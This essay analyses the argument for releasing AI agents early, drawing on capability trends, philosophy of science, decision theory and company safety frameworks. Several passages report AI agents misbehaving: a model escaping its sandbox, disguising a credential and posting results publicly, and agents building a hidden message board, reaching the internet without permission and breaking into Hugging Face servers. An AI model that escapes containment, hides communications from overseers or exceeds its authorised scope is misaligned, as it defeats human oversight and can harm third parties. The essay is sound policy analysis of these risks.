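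So the activation didn't show that the stakes had become high, but it did mean that Anthropic's October 2024 case for introducing computer use no longer covered its newest model, Opus 4. That case rested on a finding that models needed only Level 2, and the company had no such finding for Opus 4. The new safeguards didn't make up for this for agents. Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons information, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. It said the deployment measures weren't meant to address unrelated problems, which would include an agent deleting someone's mailbox.

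At that point, the October argument's implications depend on whether it was meant to justify only the timing of the first introduction, or also giving agents to more people and connecting them to more systems afterwards.

The wording favours the narrow reading. Anthropic wrote of when to "introduce" computer use and of adding it "for the first time", both of which refer to when to begin. Supporters of the broad reading can point out that Anthropic expected computer use to improve rapidly and wanted Claude to use ordinary software as a person does. And early practice is useful only if later, stronger models have the same skill. In these passages Anthropic assumed that agents would keep spreading, but didn't explain why they should or how far.

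The argument for early release doesn't support the later expansion on either reading. If it was only about when to release, it applied only to the launch of computer use, and the browser agent of August 2025 needed a separate justification. If it also covered expansion, it relied partly on the low safety level, and that reason lapsed when Anthropic could no longer confirm the level.

A defender could reply that withdrawing agents in May 2025 would have been worse, since someone would later have added agency to a stronger model all at once. That is a fair reason to keep computer use available to the people who already had it, but not to extend it to more people. To justify extending it, Anthropic needed evidence about how safe the agent had become, and its published attack rates were the right kind of evidence.

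### How much stronger agents have become

The early-release argument also depends on models being weak in a general sense, and they have become much more capable since 2024. In October 2024, Claude set a record of 14.9% on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, nearly twice the 7.7% of the next-best system. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a different test, so the score can't be compared with Claude's or with the similar score people get on the original. Astra can be more safely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 65.7% on the same test and took about 75 minutes per task to Astra's 40.

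METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured models' time horizons across the whole period. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026 and estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so a developer that reviewed its release policy annually could find that the low-stakes phase had ended months earlier.

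The individual figures are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The uncertainty is partly because the original task set had few long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, but the human completion times for those are also mostly estimates.

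ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the newest estimate of 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A stopping condition based on the number of doublings since the last safety review would therefore be harder to dispute than one based on an exact number of hours.

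METR stresses that its time horizon describes how difficult a task is, so a 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can run an office unsupervised for 27 hours. METR adds that its original tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

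Models also lag on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and METR's staff judged none of them good enough to use. The article's title overstates the 27-hour estimate.

Naam's figures could reassure someone worried about agents taking over whole jobs, but they are less reassuring for the early-release argument, because an agent can do damage without judgement. Skill at software and cybersecurity combined with poor judgement about when to stop is close to what OpenAI found in the model that escaped its sandbox to post its results. Time horizons measure skill but not judgement, so they can show that models are no longer weak, but not how much harm their failures will do.

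### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic had made the clearest case for early release, but by September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the whole industry to slow down. He called the "exponential" pace of AI development a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). His reasons for slowing down, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could attempt.

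Amodei accepted that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worried about a similar group with greater abilities, which he thought could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Counted from the essay, that means March to September 2027. This is the nearest any of these companies has come to dating the end of the low-stakes phase, in which failures do little damage, although he was writing about how fast developers should improve models and did not propose to halt training.

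Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had not delayed the sale. This is more a reason to doubt how far Anthropic will act on the warning than a reason to think the warning wrong.

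Amodei also explained that when others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents, and they were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

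Premise 4 of the early-release argument is that lessons from weak agents carry over to strong ones. If developers learn little about alignment from weak models, this premise is harder to defend, and so is releasing weak agents for the sake of the lessons.

Amodei was describing the models of 2023, and Anthropic released computer use in October 2024. The two positions could be consistent if models became informative in between. But Amodei doesn't say when that happened, and the Claude of October 2024 was still far from the models he now finds instructive.

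A better reconciliation distinguishes between kinds of lesson. Developers can learn from weak agents about failures that strong agents share, such as falling for prompt injection, but not about failures that only strong agents produce, such as deception. A small beta may also be worth running for modest lessons, while delaying a whole industry for a year requires much larger ones. Amodei can therefore hold without contradiction that computer use was worth releasing in 2024 and that a pause in 2023 was not worthwhile.

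The reconciliation weakens the early-release argument, however. The lessons that matter most for catastrophic risk can be learned only once models are capable enough to misbehave seriously, so the value of those lessons rises with the stakes. There may be a useful period when models are capable enough to reveal these problems but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Amodei's case for slowing down amounts to a proposal to lengthen that period. The period begins later than the low-stakes phase Anthropic described in 2024, and failures during it are more dangerous.

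Learning in that period doesn't always require customers either. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about failures it hasn't seen. But OpenAI learned about this failure from a strong model during its own testing, from an incident that no public release had caused.

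## Whether any result could count against the argument

A developer that releases agents in order to learn from them should be able to say which lesson would make it stop. If it can't, no result can count against the case for early release, so the lack of contrary results gives outsiders no evidence that the case is right. Philosophers of science have argued about this problem for a century, in debates over theories whose supporters could explain everything.

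### Falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls a 1919 conversation with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper described a child whose case didn't seem to fit this theory. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this case had presumably now been added to it.

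Adler could explain every case with his theory, and he counted each one as support. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits both men equally well, neither is evidence for it.

Unlike Adler's psychology, Einstein's theory of gravitation made a prediction that could have failed. It implied that stars close to the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift, but finding none would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it, and that a confirmation counts only if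 the prediction could easily have failed. He also wrote, in a footnote quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A stopping condition has to be public before the event for the same reason.

Popper knew that refuting a theory is less straightforward in practice than in logic. An observation that seems to refute a theory may come from a faulty instrument or a biased observer, so researchers have to decide whether to accept the observation. He compared them to a jury deciding on a fact.

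Popper's former colleague Imre Lakatos thought Popper underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos pointed out that Newtonians don't give up the law of gravitation when a planet strays from its predicted path. They check whether the atmosphere is distorting their observations, or propose that an undiscovered planet is pulling on the first one. Lakatos called the laws the "hard core" of a research programme and the adjustable assumptions around them its "protective belt". He thought that if Popper had asked Newtonians which experiment would make them abandon Newton, some would have been as baffled as a Marxist asked the same question about Marxism.

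It isn't a fault to protect a central idea by adjusting everything around it. Lakatos judged a research programme by what the adjustments led to, calling it progressive if it predicted new facts and degenerating if it only explained facts already known. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades in advance, and it came back after his death. Marxists, in Lakatos's account, explained the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956 only after they had happened. But Lakatos didn't want critics to reject young programmes quickly, and he thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating one if they kept its record public.

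In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the early-release argument is the claim that using weak agents makes strong ones safer. The protective belt around it consists of particular tests, monitors and access limits, which developers change whenever an agent fails. Lakatos would have allowed these changes, but he would have asked what each one let developers predict that they couldn't predict before.

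### Claims that can be false and policies that cannot

"Release agents while they are weak" is a recommendation, so no observation could make it false in the way that a missing comet would have made Halley's prediction false. The case for a policy can only be strong or weak, depending on facts about its effects and a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A critic who calls the whole argument unfalsifiable would therefore do better to object that its supporters would keep the policy whatever they learned.

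The premises, by contrast, describe the world. Developers have stated most of them too vaguely to test, but it isn't hard to make them more precise. The numbers and test designs in this table are illustrative.

| Premise | A version that someone could test | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build agents anyway | If one leading company withholds a type of agent for a year, a rival releases one | Its rivals hold back too |
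| Some failures appear only in real use | At least a tenth of the serious failures in an agent's first year never appeared in tests before release | Testers had already seen nearly all of them |
| Failures of weak agents are cheap | No single failure costs users more than a stated sum | One failure costs more |
| Lessons carry over to strong agents | Safeguards built for one model cut failures in the next, before engineers adapt them | The next model fails as often with them as without |
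| Adding agency late would be worse | People who have supervised weak agents catch more of a strong agent's errors than newcomers do | Newcomers catch just as many |

The premise about real use shows why the tightening matters. In its loose form it states only that real use reveals some failures that tests miss, so one example proves it and no number of trouble-free releases could disprove it. Examples are easy to find, even outside the field of agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. The loose premise is therefore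 true, and almost nobody disputes it. But a developer deciding whether to release an agent to 1,000 users or 10 million needs to know how many failures tests miss and how many users it takes to find them.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a condition that outsiders could check to test the claim that lessons carry over from one release to the next. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would be that similar. On this view, a large jump in ability between two releases would weaken the argument even if nothing went wrong, because the earlier release would be a poorer guide to the later one.

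The claim about late agency is the hardest to test because it compares what happened with a history in which nobody released agents until models were strong. The best anyone can do is run small experiments like the one in the table.

### How success and failure can both favour release

A developer that releases an agent early can treat either a good or a bad outcome as a reason to release more. If nothing serious goes wrong, the developer can conclude that the stakes are low and that it may expand the release. If the agent does something alarming, the developer can conclude that real use revealed a problem its tests had missed, which shows the value of releasing agents.

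OpenAI's statements contain examples of both moves. Altman says the company's nervousness in 2019 about releasing GPT-2 was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry", and he credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Here the absence of harm counts in favour of release. But OpenAI first gave a few news outlets a demonstration version, then published part of the model, and released all of it only months later. A harmless outcome would be expected if the danger was imaginary, but also if the caution worked. Nor does that outcome show that the worry was unreasonable in 2019, when nobody knew how things would turn out.

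Danger can serve more directly as a reason to continue, as when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited the need for defences against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. On its own, this reasoning would make every sign of danger a reason for speed. But Pachocki also wrote that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He didn't explain how to weigh the two considerations when they conflict.

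The pattern is less illogical than it looks, because the two results support different claims. A quiet release suggests that the stakes are low, and a surprising failure suggests that releases teach developers something. Both inferences are sound, but it is a mistake to ignore that a quiet release also suggests that releases teach developers little, and that a surprising failure also suggests that the stakes are higher.

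| Result of a release | "The stakes are low" | "Release teaches what tests miss" |
|---|---|---|
| No serious failure | More likely | Less likely |
| A serious failure that tests had missed | Less likely | More likely |

Under probability theory, the signs in each column must be opposite, because the probability someone assigns to a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to assign after seeing the result, weighted by the chance of each result. If a quiet release would raise the probability that the stakes are low, a serious failure must lower it. If failures show that releases are informative, a long run of uneventful releases is evidence that developers have stopped learning much from them. A developer can make every result look favourable only by switching to a different claim after seeing the result.

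A release with no reported problems may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that repeated testing and repair generally doesn't alert anyone to a failure that never shows up in testing. An agent that quietly copies confidential files to the wrong place, unlike one that deletes a customer's mailbox, may draw no complaints for years.

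Supporters of iteration have made the same charge against people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They argue that treating friendly behaviour in today's models as a possible disguise is like suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of trying to poison the office. They add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and patched them.

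That record supports the claim that lessons carry over. But the standard Barnett and colleagues set applies to their own side as well. They expect AI to pass through a period when it can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, and they say people will be able to notice and correct problems during that time. This is a prediction about systems that mostly don't exist yet, and they don't name an observation that would make them give it up.

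### OpenAI's inference in July 2026

The clearest test case is OpenAI's post of 20 July 2026 about the long-running model that escaped its sandbox and disguised a login credential. OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It reasoned that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs close monitoring and the ability to pause.

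This inference has a good defence. OpenAI paused, then strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring limited access, which a company indifferent to evidence wouldn't have done. The early-release argument also predicts that failures will be found early, among a small group of users. If OpenAI had noticed nothing until millions of customers had the model, that would have counted much more heavily against the argument.

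A prediction came true, but it wasn't a risky one in Popper's sense. The sceptics had made it too, so its success does little to settle the dispute. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a response on the forum LessWrong, praises the pause and the candour of OpenAI's account, but adds that, from the forum's point of view, "everything is going as predicted". People there had worried for years that a capable AI would get around its instructions to finish its task.

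Some details in OpenAI's account count against the argument. The company concluded that its tests had missed something, but it didn't add that its earlier deployments had missed it too, because earlier models weren't persistent enough to reveal it. This is evidence against the claim that lessons carry over from earlier models to later ones.

Closing the public submission also did not fully undo it. OpenAI acted quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The method was a harmless way to train a small model faster, but if the agent had posted a password or a customer's records, closing the submission would have come too late.

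OpenAI didn't name a result that would have weakened its confidence in iterative deployment. Reasonable candidates include the model evading restrictions just as seriously after the repairs, outsiders finding the problem before the company's monitors did, or the escape causing harm that outweighed the lessons. By OpenAI's account, none of this happened, and it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. If the company had listed these outcomes when internal use began, July's events would have been better evidence for its view, because a different result would have counted against it.

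The LessWrong response draws a distinction similar to one made by Lakatos. It argues that iteration can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that they are sitting on a time bomb if they "patch the marginal issue over and over". Unlike a patch, which prevents only known failures, a repair that removes the cause should also prevent failures that nobody has seen yet. For example, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and it trained the new one to remember them better. If forgetting was the cause, the new model should stop looking for ways around all its restrictions, including those that played no part in the training. The response expresses doubt that forgetting was the cause, and criticises the new safeguards for mostly catching the model's attempts without removing its motivation to make them. Anyone with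 access to the model could test this by counting its attempts to get around restrictions as well as its successes.

A harder test came within a day, on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and commits the company to keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". By then the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

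A bad enough event did change what OpenAI did, so the company doesn't treat every result as a reason to carry on as before. But it decided how bad was bad enough only after the event, and the decision was about how fast to train models and under what safeguards. A slower training schedule doesn't settle who should be using agents, which is what the early-release argument is about.

### Brundage on the burden of proof

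In March 2025, soon after OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution", Miles Brundage disputed its account of that release and complained that the company was deciding such questions in advance. Nolan reports that OpenAI seemed to him to assume that "concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, and that otherwise it should "just keep shipping". Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

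The burden of proof matters because conclusive evidence is rare. When nobody is sure whether an agent is safe, a company will release it if critics have to prove that it is dangerous, but a company that must prove safety itself will not, even if the two agree on every fact about the agent.

Brundage was inferring a mentality from a passage about history, but elsewhere in the same document OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. A year later Altman committed to "erring on the side of caution" under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence accumulates, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release. Yet that document also calls the caution over GPT-2 misplaced. A reader of both documents can't tell how much evidence of danger OpenAI would need before it held an agent back.

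### What a pilot is worth

Decision theory can turn this burden into a number. It can also show what a developer gains from a pilot, meaning a small release before a large one. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing:

E over x of [max over a of E(U given a, x)] − max over a of E(U given a)

Here a is an action, x is what the pilot reveals, and U is how good the outcome is. The first term is the expected result of choosing the best action after seeing x, and the second is the expected result of choosing the best action without seeing x.

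Take a developer that can either expand access to an agent or hold it where it is. Expansion is worth +10 if the agent is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and holding is worth 0. The developer thinks that there is a 5% chance of danger. Expanding without a pilot is then worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

This is better than holding, so a developer without further information would expand. Now suppose the developer can run a pilot first. The pilot produces a warning 80% of the time if the agent is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe.

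| Pilot result | Chance of this result | Chance of danger after it | Value of expanding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 13.5% | 29.6% | −22.6 | Hold, worth 0 |
| No warning | 86.5% | 1.2% | +8.7 | Expand |

A developer that acts on the result gets 0 after a warning and about 8.7 otherwise, which gives an expected value of 7.55 (calculated before rounding). The expected value without the pilot is 4.5, so the pilot is worth 3.05.

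If the developer would expand after either result, the average again includes the losses after a warning and returns to 4.5. The pilot then has no value, and if it harms anyone it is worse than running no pilot, because it does not improve the decision.

The example also shows where the burden of proof should lie. Expansion breaks even when 10 × (1 − p) equals 100 × p, where p is the chance of danger, so p is 1 in 11, or about 9%. After a warning, the agent is still 70% likely to be safe, but the developer should hold because the 30% chance of danger is well above 9%. Holding doesn't require overwhelming evidence when the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. If the possible loss were only 5, expansion would be right until danger was about twice as likely as safety. Developers and critics who disagree about the burden of proof may therefore disagree about the size of the harm.

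Ignoring a warning can also be correct. If the pilot gave a false alarm half the time, a warning would raise the chance of danger only to 7.8%, below the break-even point, and the developer should still expand. But the developer could have worked out beforehand that the pilot couldn't affect the choice, and so couldn't justify the pilot as a way of deciding whether to expand.

A pilot that finds no problems likewise offers little reassurance if it would miss most of them. When a pilot that detects 80% of dangers finds none, the developer can cut its risk estimate from 5% to 1.2%. If the pilot detected only 20%, the estimate would fall to about 4.5%.

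### Learning without stopping

A supporter of early release can object that the example is too narrow because it lets the developer only expand or hold. Real companies also retrain the model, add a monitor or require more approvals, and then expand. OpenAI did this with the Atlas browser agent when the company's own attacker found a way to compromise it. So learning can have value even for a developer that would never halt.

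This is correct, and adding a third action, expanding with a fix, shows how much it matters. Suppose engineers can learn from a warning what to fix. Expanding with the fix is worth 8 if the agent was safe all along, because the fix takes work, and −50 if it was dangerous, because the fix removes half of the harm. A developer that always expands, but applies the fix after a warning, has an expected value of 6.31. The pilot is worth 1.81 to this developer, even though no result would lead the developer to hold.

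Holding after a warning would still have been better, at 7.55. Fixing is the better choice only if it reduces the loss from 100 to less than 19. With a loss of 10, fixing and expanding comes to 7.91, so halting would be a mistake. The objection therefore refutes the claim that learning is worthless unless a developer is willing to stop. But the developer still has to show that a particular repair is good enough before it expands. According to its July account, OpenAI did part of this by testing its new safeguards before restoring access.

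Another objection is that a sensible decision-maker can respond to evidence without a rule written in advance. The formula assumes only that the developer takes the best available action once the result is in. A written rule could make things worse, because nobody can foresee every circumstance, and a company that strictly followed a bad threshold would either halt for trivial reasons or continue despite a danger the threshold didn't cover. OpenAI paused its long-running model without a published rule requiring it to do so.

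Bayesian statistics seems to supply further support. Statisticians use "stopping rule" for a plan about when to stop collecting data, which is different from a condition for halting expansion. Suppose that two testers each record 3 failures in 100 attempts. One had planned to make exactly 100 attempts, and the other had planned to continue until the third failure. If p is the chance of failure, the probability of each tester's data is proportional to

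p³ × (1 − p)⁹⁷

The testers' stopping plans change only a constant factor in the likelihood, which cancels when a Bayesian compares values of p. Both testers should therefore reach the same conclusion about the agent if they started with the same beliefs and reported all their attempts. By extension, a developer that never said when it would stop can interpret its results as accurately as one that did.

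### Whether the developer will act on the evidence

These objections are right about what evidence means and how an ideal decision-maker would use it. The case for writing a rule beforehand is that real decision-makers change between making the plan and seeing the result.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will later prefer to abandon it, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. In the example, suppose that customers agree to a pilot only if the developer promises to hold after a warning, and that the developer has no business without those customers. Holding after a warning costs the developer 25 in refunds and lost sales. Beforehand, making and keeping the promise is worth 7.55 − 0.135 × 25, or about 4.2, which is better than no business. After a warning, however, expanding has an expected cost of 22.6, which is less than the cost of holding. The developer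 then prefers to break its promise, and customers who can work this out have no reason to believe it. The developer has a stronger incentive to break the promise if other people bear part of the harm. Publishing the rule helps by making a breach visible and damaging to the developer, and it helps more if someone else can enforce the rule.

Escalation of commitment, in which people who feel responsible for a bad decision invest more in it, is a separate problem because it affects people whose incentives haven't changed. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play executives who were dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had picked a division for an earlier round of funding and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who learned that somebody else had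 made the failed choice gave the division about $9 million.

Staw's subjects were students spending imaginary money, and a company has lawyers, rivals and a board to restrain it. Still, the managers who launched an agent usually judge whether its failures matter, and Staw's result suggests that they will be lenient. Having the managers agree to a threshold before the launch, or having someone who had no part in the launch judge the failures, would reduce this bias.

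OpenAI's conduct in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in shows how evidence can go unused. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. According to Axios, on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage, the security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed the exposed credentials and later rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

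This can be explained without escalation or time inconsistency, because the people who had seen the warning signs were not the people making the decision. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. That separation weakens the expectation that developers will notice problems and correct course in time, and it adds a reason for rules that doesn't depend on bias. If OpenAI had required staff to halt an evaluation after any unauthorised internet access until someone explained it, they could have acted in May without understanding what the agents were doing. That rule is easier to write now than it was then, and a laboratory that runs thousands of tests would need to keep false alarms rare.

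Standards can also drift without anyone deciding to lower them. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* asks readers what red lines they would have drawn in 2016 if someone had described an AI of 2026 to them. This AI writes whole programs by itself and constantly tries to escape its sandbox, but monitors catch the serious attempts that people know about. Most people in 2016 would probably have drawn a red line well before that point. Some of the change since then is legitimate, because developers have learned which behaviours they can contain, but some of it may be habit. Without a red line written down at the time, it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to each.

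After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule for its own training and testing that reverses the burden of proof Brundage had complained about. When monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of danger. Applying the rule to agents that customers already rely on would be more disruptive, since a false alarm could interrupt thousands of people's work.

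## Thresholds in company safety policies and in law

The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since 2023 are a strong answer to the charge that developers never said when they would stop. The frameworks name dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do when a model acquires one. Policy researchers call such a rule an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Some of these rules contain almost every part of a stopping condition, but because they mostly concern catastrophes, they don't specify when a company should stop giving a browser agent to more people.

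### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of these frameworks, came closest to a complete stopping condition. Version 1.0, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). In it, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay new releases whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

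Anthropic planned to test a model for the next level's abilities every time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The company aimed to set each test to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that just missed triggering one test would then still be below the dangerous level at the next, after growing fourfold. For autonomy, the trigger was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to self-replication.

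If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the investigation confirmed that the model was close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the level's containment measures in place. If a released model was later found capable of passing the tests, Anthropic would "halt further deployment to new customers" and check existing uses for serious risks.

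This last rule is a real stopping condition for expansion. It has a measure, a threshold and an action, and Anthropic published it before it was needed. Its weaknesses are that Anthropic judged its own tests and didn't specify when sales to new customers could resume.

By May 2025 Anthropic had replaced the fixed tests with a rule that it had to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. This rule put Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to reduce the risk by other means if it couldn't apply the required safeguards at once. If those means also failed, it had to replace the model with a less capable one until it could meet the standard.

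Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding and say that at each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

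A duty to delay remains in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

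Neither duty applies in a close race against one careless rival, when a promise to stop would be most useful. The duty to delay when ahead also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore release Anthropic from that duty by catching up, even if no one had shown that either company's model was safe.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

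The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

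OpenAI states its requirement to stop more bluntly than any other company, but it also decides which safeguards are enough to lift that requirement. It could therefore promise GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers despite the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, as long as it had settled on safeguards it considered sufficient. In practice, a Critical rating requires more safeguards but doesn't keep a model off the market.

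Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. The company tests its models for early signs of these capabilities. When a model reaches a level, the company decides whether the safeguards are adequate for release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including these three, promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

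The table compares the policies on five of the six parts of a stopping condition. All of the policies have the sixth, publication before the event.

| Policy | Measure and threshold | Action | Judge | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, 2023 | Test results, such as 50% success on autonomy tasks | Pause training, and stop taking new customers for a released model | Anthropic | For training, next safety level defined and containment in place |
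| Anthropic, version 2.2, 2025 | Named abilities, mostly without a fixed test score | Add safeguards or, failing that, withdraw the model | Anthropic | Required safeguards in place |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Automated AI research, including a doubled pace of progress | Delay, but only in two competitive situations | Anthropic | Strong safety argument, precautions equal to rivals', or loss of its lead |
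| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical abilities | Withhold release or halt development | OpenAI | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Withhold release | Google | Safeguards that Google considers adequate |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risks that each company defines as intolerable | Do not develop or deploy | Each company | Risks below the company's thresholds |

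These policies are far more complete than the launch statements for agents, almost none of which had a threshold. Their main weakness is that each developer judges itself. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers may publish criticism but cannot block a release.

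If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its rivals pose the same risk, it also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to approve the assessment. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus.

### What the thresholds leave out

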